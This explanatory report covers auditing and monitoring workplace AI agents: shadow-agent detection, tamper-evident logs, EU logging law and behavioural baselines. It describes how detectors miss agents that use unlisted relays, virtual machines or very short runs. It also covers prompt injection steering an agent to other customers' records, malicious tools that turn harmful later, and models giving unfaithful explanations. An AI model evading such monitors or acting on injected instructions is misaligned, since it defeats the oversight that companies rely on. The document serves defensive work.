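Permissions are a poor substitute for the limits of a task, because a permission to send mail allows a letter to any customer, with any prices in it. Dana's company could add the missing details by storing the request, the customer's number and the approved draft under the delegation number.

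Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed a delegation from proof that the person understood and intended its effects. A digital signature on the request to "prepare the renewal letter" would show that Dana's key authorised the task, but not that Dana wanted the agent to offer a discount. To show that, the company would need Dana's approval of the final text.

### Agents that nobody registered

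All of these arrangements depend on the company knowing about the agent. But an employee can write a short script that sends mail to a model and runs the commands it returns. If the script uses the employee's login, the mail server's log entries look just like those for a borrowed login, and the agent isn't in any registry.

Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents" and warn that burdensome registration will produce more of them. They recommend making the approved route easier than the unapproved one. Companies also need ways to find the agents that employees have already built. Microsoft added documentation for a preview of AI agent discovery in June, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026).

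In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November 2026 study, Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that detects AI tools on employees' own machines. It looks for connections to known AI services and checks whether the connected program also runs commands. It also looks for AI software, settings and traces of past use. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and contains 184 entries for AI services. The program shows the employee a notice about the company's AI policy, but does not read prompts or block anything.

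### The behavioural twins test

Companies often find unknown malware by its behaviour, but Canale and Soulis argue that the pattern of contacting a remote service and then running commands cannot identify an agent, because ordinary software does the same. For example, an installer may download a package and run its setup script.

They make the argument precise by dividing what a detector can observe about a program into behaviour (β) and identity (ι). Behaviour includes the processes a program starts and the timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give them the same result, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program.

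To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents. Most kept a connection open to a real AI service, using an invalid key so that no model answered, and sent harmless commands to a command shell. They compared these agents with nine benign programs. Three ran the same scripts as agents but contacted a service with no AI, such as a public list of software packages. Five did ordinary development work, and one tested a specific way Agent Detector might raise a false alarm.

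They ran everything five times on one workstation and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. In the table, a program counts as flagged by a method if that method flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Method | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Benign programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | The file names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | A script runner, such as Python, with a secure web connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
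| Broad behaviour rule | Any program with such a connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Known AI services combined with behaviour, settings and installed software | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins, as any rule that catches the matching agents must. Their fourth false alarm was a routine software installation with `npm`, a common tool for developers. On the workstation, the broad rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program. Rules this simple would therefore interrupt many people who were not running agents.

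Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after it failed on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents it finds runs from 74% to 100%. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12.

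In three further tests, the method missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, one that ran inside a virtual Linux system, and one that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. In normal use the program scans once an hour, so it would miss most agents that run so briefly.

An hourly scan can miss even a long-running agent. Several AI providers share network addresses with unrelated services, and Agent Detector can identify these providers only while the name that the agent looked up remains in Windows' DNS cache. In the tests, the name stayed there for no more than about five minutes, so an agent that opened one connection and kept it for an hour would be identifiable only at the beginning. In a separate test, an agent that connected intermittently to a provider with its own addresses appeared in 15 of 40 scans.

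The study supports tying behaviour to the identity of the software and the service it contacts, but it does not rule out better behavioural methods. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector could use finer details, such as how a model's answer arrives piece by piece or the delay before the next command, but they did not test any real agents against such a detector.

Finding an agent also does not establish what its user knew about the company's policy. When an employee accepts its notice, Agent Detector writes an entry to the Windows log under that employee's account. Canale and Soulis warn that any program running under the account could write the same entry. An unregistered agent on Dana's laptop could therefore log an acceptance in Dana's name.

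## Protecting, keeping and reading the audit trail

An entry in the log can be false from the start, as when an unregistered agent logs a policy acceptance in Dana's name. It can also become false later if someone edits it. Cryptography can expose the edit, but it can't correct an entry that was false when written. The log may also contain customers' emails and a detailed account of Dana's working day, so the company has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

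### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a common hash function designed to make it impractical to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the hash before it:

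```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

Here `e_i` is the text of entry *i*, `h_i` is the hash stored with it, and `h_(i-1)` is the hash of the previous entry. The sign `||` joins two pieces of text end to end, and `H` is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, `h_0`, for which Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

Suppose the log of the renewal letter has five entries, one for each tool call. Entry 3 shows that the agent opened contract C-2091, which belongs to another customer. To hide the mistake, an administrator changes the number to C-2087, the correct contract. The table shows the stored hashes, which are invented and shortened to four characters.

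| Entry | Original log | Only entry 3 changed | Entry 3 changed and hashes recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search mail | `7c1e` | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| 2. Open account | `b204` | `b204` | `b204` |
| 3. Open contract | `e95a` | `e95a`, but the text now gives `41d7` | `41d7` |
| 4. Write draft | `0f38` | `0f38` | `c6b2` |
| 5. Send letter | `a3d6` | `a3d6` | `592e` |

If the administrator changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 3 gets `41d7` but finds `e95a` in the log. Replacing the stored hash with `41d7` moves the mismatch to entry 4, whose hash depends on the old value. The administrator therefore has to recalculate entries 4 and 5 as well, which takes a computer almost no time. Every hash in the log then matches, and an auditor can detect the change only if someone else has kept the original last hash, `a3d6`, to compare with the new one, `592e`.

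The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's owner can't rewrite it, such as with an outside auditor or a timestamping service. That one hash protects every entry before it. The copy also lets an auditor detect entries missing from the end of the log. Replaying the chain can't do this alone, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has cut the log short. The first three entries of Dana's log would pass a replay by themselves, and an auditor would need the outside copy of `h_5` to know that two are missing.

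The copy protects only entries that existed when it was made. If the company sends the latest hash to its auditor at midnight, the administrator has until then to rewrite the record of a letter sent at 10:46.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply these methods to agents' tool calls. Their prototype records eight things about each action:

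- the tool and inputs that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their verdicts
- any human approval, including who gave it and what they saw
- the action that actually ran
- its result
- the documents and earlier results that the agent had used
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- the agent that delegated the work, if any, and the limits it set

Recording the proposed action separately from the one that ran is useful when a policy check changes a request, as in OWASP's customer-table example.

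The recorder writes each event in a fixed binary format before hashing it. In JSON, two programs can write the same event with the fields in a different order, which would change the hash even though the content is the same.

After every 100 events, the recorder combines their hashes into a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. Checking a single event requires only seven other hashes from the tree, not the other 99 events. The recorder combines the final value with the one from the previous batch and posts the result to a public blockchain. If Dana's customer disputed the log, the company could reveal the event for the letter, and the customer could check it against the blockchain without seeing anyone else's records.

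Most companies wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both parties already trust it. A blockchain is useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper.

The prototype adds little delay. In tests with 10,000 artificial events, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. (The abstract describes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the prototype adds to a plain log, but they are totals.) At the end of each batch, preparing the blockchain transaction raised the delay to about 30 milliseconds. The pattern was similar for 38 events from real runs of a coding agent.

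Posting the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The estimates assume a batch of 100 events and one event per second, so the recorder posts a hash every 100 seconds. Office agents may be much slower, and if the company's agents wrote one renewal letter every ten minutes, with five tool calls each, a batch would take more than three hours to fill. Until then, someone could rewrite its events without contradicting the blockchain. The company should therefore close batches after a fixed time rather than a fixed number of events.

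Bindschaedler and colleagues also altered a 10,000-event log at ten positions and checked whether each set of protections revealed the change.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

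The chain missed changes to the final event because this design stores each event's hash in the next event, and no event follows the last one. The edits must have left the other hashes unchanged, since an attacker who recalculated them would have produced a consistent log. The last row is therefore closest to the case of the dishonest administrator in Dana's company, and only the outside copy exposed that change. There were no false alarms. The test covered only ten positions in a single run, so it mainly confirms that the software works as the mathematics predicts.

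The prototype also made the log easier to search. In an artificial case of prompt injection, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the field for policy checks returned only the correct event. A similar text search for a delegation returned 13 matches, one of them correct. These gains come from the named fields rather than the hashes, so a company that already stores structured traces would probably gain less. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed both the failures and the queries, and no independent investigators tried the system on a real incident.

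### Approvals and waivers

A log of tool calls starts when the agent runs, but a bad letter may result from a decision someone made months earlier. Ojewale and colleagues propose a record that covers the whole life of an AI system, from training the original model through choosing, adapting, testing and deploying it to monitoring it in use. Dana's company did not train the model, so its record would begin when it chose the model. When someone changes the assistant's instructions, tools or searchable documents, the record should show the new version and who made the change.

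The framework adds three kinds of human decision to these technical events. An approval authorises something, such as releasing a new version. A waiver allows an exception to a rule, usually for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the company has a licence for some data. Each is recorded with the person responsible, the reason, any conditions and links to supporting documents.

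Suppose an investigator finds a different renewal letter that the assistant sent on 14 September without anyone's approval. This entry, with invented values, would show why.

```
{
  "event_type": "RiskWaiver",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-01T09:15:00Z",
  "actor": "head-of-sales",
  "deployment_id": "renewal-assistant-prod",
  "details": {
    "statement": "No approval for letters under EUR 5,000",
    "rationale": "Quarter-end backlog",
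    "expires": "2026-09-30",
    "references": ["risk-review-118"] },
  "prev_hash": "5d90...",
  "curr_hash": "e417..."
}
```

After reading the waiver, the investigator would ask the head of sales why a backlog justified the exception, and check that the letter was under the limit. If the waiver were missing, the investigator might suspect a fault in the harness instead.

A company can also define which events must appear together. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of requiring an approval before every deployment. An auditor could then search for deployments without one. This can reveal a missing entry that the hash chain cannot, because the chain doesn't record which events should exist.

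There is little evidence yet about how well the framework works in practice. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that it is feasible, and describe how it would help in two hypothetical cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant. They report no measurements of the library's speed and no trials with auditors. The library records training, deployments, requests and human decisions, but has no dedicated event type for an agent's tool calls. A company could link it to a tool-call log by putting the same `deployment_id` in both.

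### What a protected log cannot show

A log can have a valid hash chain and still be incomplete. If the harness sent Dana's letter without notifying the recorder, the log would have four entries and all four would pass the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee completeness. It can reveal a missing batch, but not an event that never reached the recorder. As future work, they suggest running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make bypassing the recorder harder, but still possible.

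An entry may also already be false when the software writes it. For example, a faulty harness could record Dana's approval before Dana has read the draft. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend attaching a digital signature that ties the approver to the particular action. Even with these signatures, an attacker who controls the machine can write new false entries that fit the chain, so an investigator has to work out when the attacker got in before deciding which entries to trust.

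Redpanda argues in *AI agent audit trails* that an agent's own account of its actions is only testimony, and that infrastructure the agent cannot touch should create the record. This is good advice, although Redpanda sells gateways that do this. A separate gateway protects the log from the agent but not from the company, which usually controls both the gateway and the agent. The outside copy of the latest hash is still necessary if the company might want to change the record.

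Agents' stated reasons need even more caution. Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and versions, it can raise privacy problems, and some model suppliers may forbid logging it. Ojewale and colleagues add that an audit trail shows the order of events, not what caused them. They cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on language models giving explanations that do not match how they reached their answers.

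A hash can prove that nobody has changed the text in a `reasoning` field, but not that the text gives the agent's real reason. If Dana's agent had read an email with a hidden instruction and then opened the wrong contract, an investigator with the inputs could rerun the task many times with and without the email and compare how often the agent made the mistake. This would give better evidence about the cause than the agent's explanation, but it would need a full copy of the customer's email.

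### Keeping enough text without exposing it

Full content capture stores more personal data than a company might expect. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so the results of Dana's mail search were in five of the six requests to the model. If the company captured every request, its log would contain five copies of the customer's emails, and a sixth if it also captured the tool's result. Anyone who later had to delete one of those emails would need to find every copy.

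The main ways to reduce this risk protect against different people.

| Method | What an investigator can still see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The events and any text that remains | It may miss personal data or remove the evidence |
| Encryption | Everything, once someone provides the key | Anyone with the key can read the text, and losing the key makes it unreadable |
| Restricted access | Everything, with permission | An administrator or a stolen account may still get in |
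| Separate storage of text | The events at any time, and the text until someone deletes it | The second store needs its own protection and may lose the text |

Redaction is the only one of these methods that keeps sensitive text from ever being stored, as long as the software redacts before it saves anything. But software that removes prices from every letter would also remove the other customer's prices, which are the subject of the complaint. Redaction also has to happen before the software calculates the hash, because removing a name afterwards would cause a mismatch in the chain, just as tampering would.

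Storing the text separately avoids this problem if the chain contains only a hash of it. The company can then delete the letter and leave the chain intact. Agent Flight Recorder works this way and can also encrypt each event's text with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can be given only those three keys. The tool names and times remain readable, so encryption does not hide when Dana's agent searched mail or sent a letter.

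Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting only an event's key does not erase anything, because the recorder calculates that key from a key for the event's batch. Someone with the batch key could calculate it again. The recorder also calculates the batch key from a master secret, so by the same logic the batch key can be recalculated for as long as the master secret exists. To erase one email, it would be safer to delete the encrypted text and its backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys would satisfy European data-protection law.

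Dana's company could reasonably keep the event log for a long time and store the text separately, encrypted, for a shorter time. Someone outside Dana's management could hold the keys. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favouring metadata over raw text and recording who reads the audit trail. Those access records would show if a manager had been reading an employee's prompts without a good reason.

### An agent's log as a record of its user

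Every action by Dana's agent begins with Dana, so even without any text, the trace shows when Dana asked for the letter and roughly how long Dana took to approve it. Over a year, similar records would show when Dana starts work, how many letters Dana handles and how long Dana spends on each approval.

Approval times are useful for safety. If employees approve long letters within two seconds, they are probably not reading them, and the approvals offer little protection. But a manager could use the same figures to rank staff by speed, which would encourage employees to approve letters without reading them. The company could reduce this pressure by reporting approval times for a whole team and requiring a specific reason to look up one person.

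Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers. Logs can also help employees. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and find that few documented systems reliably make actions traceable, limited and contestable. If the company blamed Dana for the wrong prices, the log might show that the agent changed the draft after Dana approved it, but Dana would need access to the log to make that argument.

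### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to log what an AI system does, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The relevant articles appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the text with the July 2026 amendments:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
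- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can override either six-month minimum. Article 12 lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and it does not mention hash chains or prompts. A log that a company's own administrator can edit could therefore comply, unless another rule or standard requires more.

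These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

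Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards remain unfinished. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of workplace agents often change models and tools, so they may repeatedly have to decide whether a change is significant.

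Most workplace agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category. A renewal letter to a business customer is not an Annex III use, so the Act would not require Dana's company to log it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists Annex III's employment uses as recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and termination decisions. Annex III also covers credit checks on individuals.

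Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding human approval does not stop a system in these categories from being high-risk. Several agents also count as one system if their combined work materially influences a decision about a person, so an employer could not avoid the rules by using one agent to read applications, another to summarise them and a third to rank the candidates. Systems for narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people.

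General office assistants are harder to classify. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed managers using the assistant to assess staff. A company that repurposes a general assistant to screen job applicants can also become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

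The table applies these rules to some examples, following the Commission's draft where the Act is unclear.

| Workplace agent | Likely high-risk? | AI Act logging duty |
|---|---|---|
| Writes renewal letters to business customers | No | None |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assigns shifts based on workers' past behaviour | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
| Checks an individual's creditworthiness for a bank | Yes | From 2 December 2027, with the logs kept under financial-services law |
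| Does general office work, with advertising that suggests staff appraisals | Probably | From 2 December 2027 |

Software that reads agents' logs could itself be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance in the employment category. An AI tool that checks the renewal assistant for faults would probably fall outside that category, but one that uses the same records to score Dana and Dana's colleagues could fall within it.

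The retention periods described earlier may be too short for high-risk uses. Purview's default of 180 days is at least one day short of six months, and ChatGPT's compliance logs are available for only 30 days. The Act limits the duty to logs under the company's control, but does not specify whether this includes logs that a vendor holds and the company could have copied. A company that uses such a product for recruitment should export the logs rather than assume the duty does not cover them.

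### Data protection, workplace monitoring and financial records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the log of Dana's ordinary renewal assistant because the log contains information about Dana and the customer's staff. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR does not depend on whether the agent is high-risk. It requires a company to have a legal basis for collecting personal data, tell people about the collection, collect no more data than it needs and keep the data no longer than necessary. The company should therefore choose a retention period for each purpose. For example, it might need the event record until the next annual renewal but the text of the emails for only a few weeks.

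Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to assess the risks before it starts any processing that is likely to be high-risk for the people concerned, which may include large-scale monitoring of employees. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to use the provider's instructions in this assessment.

The GDPR also lets each country add rules for employees' data, so a multinational company may need different settings in different offices. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees, a say over technical systems for monitoring staff behaviour or performance. German courts have applied it to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use them that way. A detailed agent log that names the user could easily meet that test.

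Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, a financial institution must keep the logs of its high-risk systems with the records that EU financial-services law already requires. For example, Article 16 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms to record calls and electronic messages about clients' orders and keep them for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

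Whether this rule applies depends on the subject of the message, not the kind of software that wrote it. If an agent at an investment firm emailed a client about an order, the firm would have to keep the email even if the agent was not high-risk under the AI Act. It is less clear that the firm would have to keep a record of the agent's earlier mail searches, although an investigator might need that record to find out why the email contained an error.

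## What a baseline of normal agent behaviour requires

An investigator with a complete, protected record of Dana's run still needs something to compare it with. Security teams have long compared employees' actions with their usual behaviour, but several of the signals they rely on work badly for agents.

### Behaviour analytics for people

Behaviour analytics software learns how each user normally works and flags large departures. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by a security chief at Exabeam, lists typical inputs: the systems an employee uses, login patterns, data use and administrative actions. The method can catch a thief with a stolen password, because the thief will probably not work the way the account's owner does. Exabeam sells this kind of software, and SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure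 AI agents* (2026) reports that the company has extended it to agent activity in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini.

Working hours are a good signal for people. If an employee who never works at night opens files at 3 am, someone may have stolen their password. But an agent can run at any hour. If Dana schedules the renewal assistant to draft letters overnight, its activity at 3 am is normal.

Speed and volume limits that suit people also fail for agents. In Dana's trace, the assistant searched the mail and opened an account and a contract in less than 20 seconds, which would look suspicious if a person did it. According to the Exabeam article in TechRadar, an agent may use dozens of services within seconds in one workflow, so these limits would flag ordinary runs.

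An agent's location is where its software runs, not where its user sits. If the assistant signs in with Dana's account from a data centre abroad, software that checks for impossible travel will place Dana in two countries at once. The logged IP address may also belong to the platform, as it did in Graeber's Entra test.

When the agent uses Dana's login, its activity also becomes part of Dana's baseline. After a few months of overnight drafting, the software would treat 3 am activity on Dana's account as normal, and a thief could use the account at that hour without standing out.

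These signals can still help if the software compares the agent's activity with its own past activity. Activity at 3 am would be odd for an assistant that had only run during office hours. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that objectives and constraints make agents more predictable in some respects, although agents may also be better at evading detection.

People are becoming harder to predict. Abnormal AI's *When the baseline changes* gives the example of accounting staff using PowerShell, a tool for controlling computers with typed commands. This used to be a reliable sign of a break-in, but accountants now use language models to write code.

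### Purpose, history and peers

A company can base its idea of normal on the agent's declared purpose, the agent's past runs, or the runs of similar agents.

A declared purpose is a written description of the task and the permitted actions. For the renewal assistant, it might allow searching the user's mail, accessing one customer's account and contract, writing one draft, and sending one letter after approval. The company can use this description from the first run, and a reviewer can check it before anything has gone wrong. If the assistant opened a second customer's account, the company could identify the breach without statistics.

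Such descriptions are hard to write for agents that choose their own steps. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey by Salt Security, a vendor, of more than 380 security and technology professionals. In the survey, 77% said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed. A description can also allow too much. If it permits the assistant to send letters, it permits 200 letters in one night unless someone set a limit.

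Permitted tools may not work as described. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses malicious MCP servers whose tools differ from their published descriptions, or behave well at first and cause harm later. A list of permitted tools would not reveal either problem. Ramil and colleagues propose checking the agent itself by comparing its measured behaviour with that of the model it is supposed to use, which could expose a secret change of model.

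The agent's history shows habits that nobody wrote down. *TraceAegis* (2025) prompts a language model to turn past behaviour into rules by merging similar behaviours, keeping the conditions that appear in most examples and removing outliers. From the renewal assistant's runs, the model might derive the rule that the assistant opens a contract only after opening the same customer's account. But removing outliers can also remove legitimate but rare steps, such as a legal-dispute check that only 2% of letters need.

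A new agent has no history, and some agents never build one. Help Net Security reports a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it, so it could not add the activity to any agent's history.

A new agent can be compared with similar agents from its first day, before it has a history of its own. Comparing agents with each other also avoids false alarms in busy periods. If every AI sales assistant opens three times as many contracts in the last week of a quarter, a comparison with the previous month would flag all of them. However, comparing assistants only with each other could miss a faulty update that makes them all open too many contracts, because no single assistant would stand out.

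Agents that do the same job may also differ for harmless reasons. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) ran the same three kinds of task with five models. Average output ranged from 106 to 561 tokens, and average response time from 0.6 to 12.9 seconds. One assistant's normal cost or speed is therefore a poor baseline for an assistant that uses a different model.

A company could combine all three, using the declared purpose to set firm limits, history to estimate usual amounts, and similar agents as a comparison for new deployments and busy periods. It should also keep its hand-written rules for known attacks. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public information, said such rules have historically worked better than automatic anomaly flags.

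### A baseline as a distribution of runs

There is no single correct run for a renewal letter. The assistant might need five tool calls for one customer and eight for another. A baseline therefore has to describe a range of runs and how likely each one is under stated conditions:

```
P(x | task, agent version, user, permissions)
```

Here `x` is a set of measurements of one run, `P` is probability, and the vertical bar means "given". A run is anomalous if its measurements are very unlikely given the conditions it ran under.

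Normal behaviour can vary with the task, the agent's version, the employee using it and the files it can access. A renewal letter needs one customer's account, while a quarterly review needs many. A new version of the agent may search more often before it writes. One employee may look after three large customers and another sixty small ones. An agent with access to one folder will behave differently from one that can search all the company's files.

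Adding conditions leaves fewer runs to learn from. With 21 users, three tasks and four versions of the agent in a year, there are 252 combinations. If the agent completes 3,000 runs that year, each combination has about 12 on average. The company might pool the runs of employees who do the same job, but it could then miss behaviour that is unusual for only one of them.

The table lists features that a company could measure, with invented values for Dana's run.

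| Feature | Dana's run | Possible anomaly | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Mail, account, contract, draft, send | A file-sharing tool | Agent's spans |
| Order | Draft, approval, send | Send before approval | Span times and approval record |
| Arguments | Contract C-2087 | A mail search for "password" | Captured tool inputs |
| Records touched | One account, one contract, a few emails | Another customer's account | Logs of the database, document store and mail server |
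| Destinations | The customer's address | A personal address | Mail server's log |
| Volume | 5 tool calls | 45 tool calls | Agent's spans |
| Cost | 77,600 tokens in, 1,180 out | Ten times as many | Model spans |
| Errors | None | Repeated refusals of access | Spans and the tools' logs |
| Approvals | Dana approved the draft | No approval, or one within two seconds | Harness or a custom span |

OpenTelemetry's default spans omit the arguments and approvals, so a company with only these spans could build a good baseline for cost but a poor one for whose records the agent opened.

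TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, recommends building each agent's baseline from the logs of the systems it acts on. The company using the agent holds these logs even when a vendor runs the agent, and the agent does not write them. The logs rarely include the task, so the company must link them to the request that started the run. In Salt Security's survey, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome.

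The company also has to decide which differences count. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures how an agent's stored memories change its actions. The system counts any difference in the choice of tool, the arguments or the structure of the planned calls as a change, but excludes unrelated failures such as server outages. It then assesses separately whether the change affected security or the task. A company could likewise record a harmless change in the order of two searches without treating it as an incident.

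### Novelty checks, z-scores and fingerprints

A novelty check flags anything the agent has not done before in the same task. It works well for tools, because the assistant uses the same few each time, but less well for recipients, because almost every letter goes to a new address. For recipients, it is better to check whether the address belongs to the customer whose account the assistant opened.

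For amounts, analysts often use a z-score, which measures how far a value is from the average in units of the usual spread:

```
z = (value - average) / standard deviation
```

Suppose the assistant reads an average of ten emails per letter, with a standard deviation of three. A run that reads 22 emails has a z-score of 4, and a company that flags scores above 3 would examine it.

The same increase in token count can be normal for one agent and anomalous for another. In Bhardwaj's tests, Mistral-Large-3 produced an average of 561 tokens with a standard deviation of 346, while Llama-4-Maverick averaged 106 with a standard deviation of 20. An extra 346 tokens would give a z-score of 1 for Mistral-Large-3 and about 17 for Llama-4-Maverick.

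Z-scores also treat each feature separately. The number of steps and the cost usually rise together, so one long run could cause two alerts. AgentAssay, a testing framework, combines many features into what Bhardwaj calls a behavioural fingerprint. This is a list of numbers from six groups:

- the share of steps that use each tool
- the length, depth and branching of the run
- the length and complexity of the output
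- the mix of actions, such as reasoning and tool calls
- errors and recoveries
- total and average cost

Dana's run has 11 steps if each model call and tool call counts as one. Each of the five tools is called once, so its share of the steps is 1/11, or 0.09. If the assistant also opened 40 other customers' accounts, with a model call before each, the run would have 91 steps. The account tool's share would rise to 41/91, or 0.45, and every other tool's share would fall to 0.01.

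AgentAssay compares a group of baseline runs with a group of new runs, using a statistic called Hotelling's T²:

```
T² = (n_b × n_c) / (n_b + n_c) × dᵀ S⁻¹ d
```

Here `n_b` and `n_c` are the numbers of baseline and new runs, and `d` is the difference between their average fingerprints. `S` describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A difference therefore counts more in a feature that is usually stable, and the test does not count a joint rise in length and cost twice. The software reports a change if T² exceeds a threshold that depends on the numbers of runs and features.

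The fingerprint measures how often the agent used each tool, but it omits much of what matters for Dana's letter, including the order of the calls, their arguments, the records, the recipient and the approval. If the assistant opened contract C-2091 instead of C-2087, the fingerprint would barely change. Before the test, AgentAssay also reduces the features to the few combinations that explain 95% of the variation. This can discard a feature that hardly varied in the baseline, even though a change in that feature may be the clearest sign of trouble.

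Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected behavioural changes with a power of 0.86 (0.79 in some places in the paper), while tests of whether the agent passed its task had a power of 0. Power normally means the share of real changes that a test detects. But the agents passed every task, so the pass/fail tests had no failures to detect. Bhardwaj had not yet run the planned tests with deliberate faults, so it is unclear which real changes the fingerprints found. The experiment shows that fingerprints respond to differences that a pass rate misses, but not how often they would detect a harmful one.

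### Forty other customers' records

Suppose the assistant has prepared 300 renewal letters, opening only one customer account for each. While preparing another, it opens that customer's account and then those of 40 other customers. The new run is clearly anomalous, but its z-score is undefined because the standard deviation of the earlier runs is zero. A novelty check on the number of accounts would flag the run.

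Suppose Dana had asked for a quarterly review of 41 customers. The assistant would have to open 41 accounts, and a run that opened only one would be the anomaly.

A baseline that mixed the two tasks could miss the problem with the letter. If the assistant had written 300 letters and completed 100 reviews of 41 customers each, the average would be 11 accounts per run, with a standard deviation of 17.3. A letter that opened 41 accounts would have a z-score of only 1.7.

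If two tasks produce the same tool calls, the runs resemble the behavioural twins of Canale and Soulis, and software that sees only the calls can't tell them apart. Canale and Soulis argue that agents do what their users ask, so a company should ask whether it authorised the tool rather than whether the tool's behaviour looks malicious. But an agent open to prompt injection may act on someone else's instructions, so the company also has to check whether it authorised the particular task.

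The following data would help to separate the two cases.

| Data | Renewal letter | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| Task in the delegation record | Write to one customer | Review 41 customers |
| Customers in the request | One | 41 |
| Permissions in the token | Read one account | Read 41 accounts |
| Usual destination of the result | The customer | An internal report |
| Date | Before the contract expires | End of the quarter |

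The list of customers is the strongest evidence because the company can check it against every account the agent opened. Checking only the number of accounts would miss a review in which the agent opened 36 of Dana's accounts and five of a colleague's. The date is weak evidence because an attacker can wait until the end of the quarter.

The harness should save Dana's request before the agent reads any email, so that the company can learn what the task was from the request rather than from the agent's later explanation.

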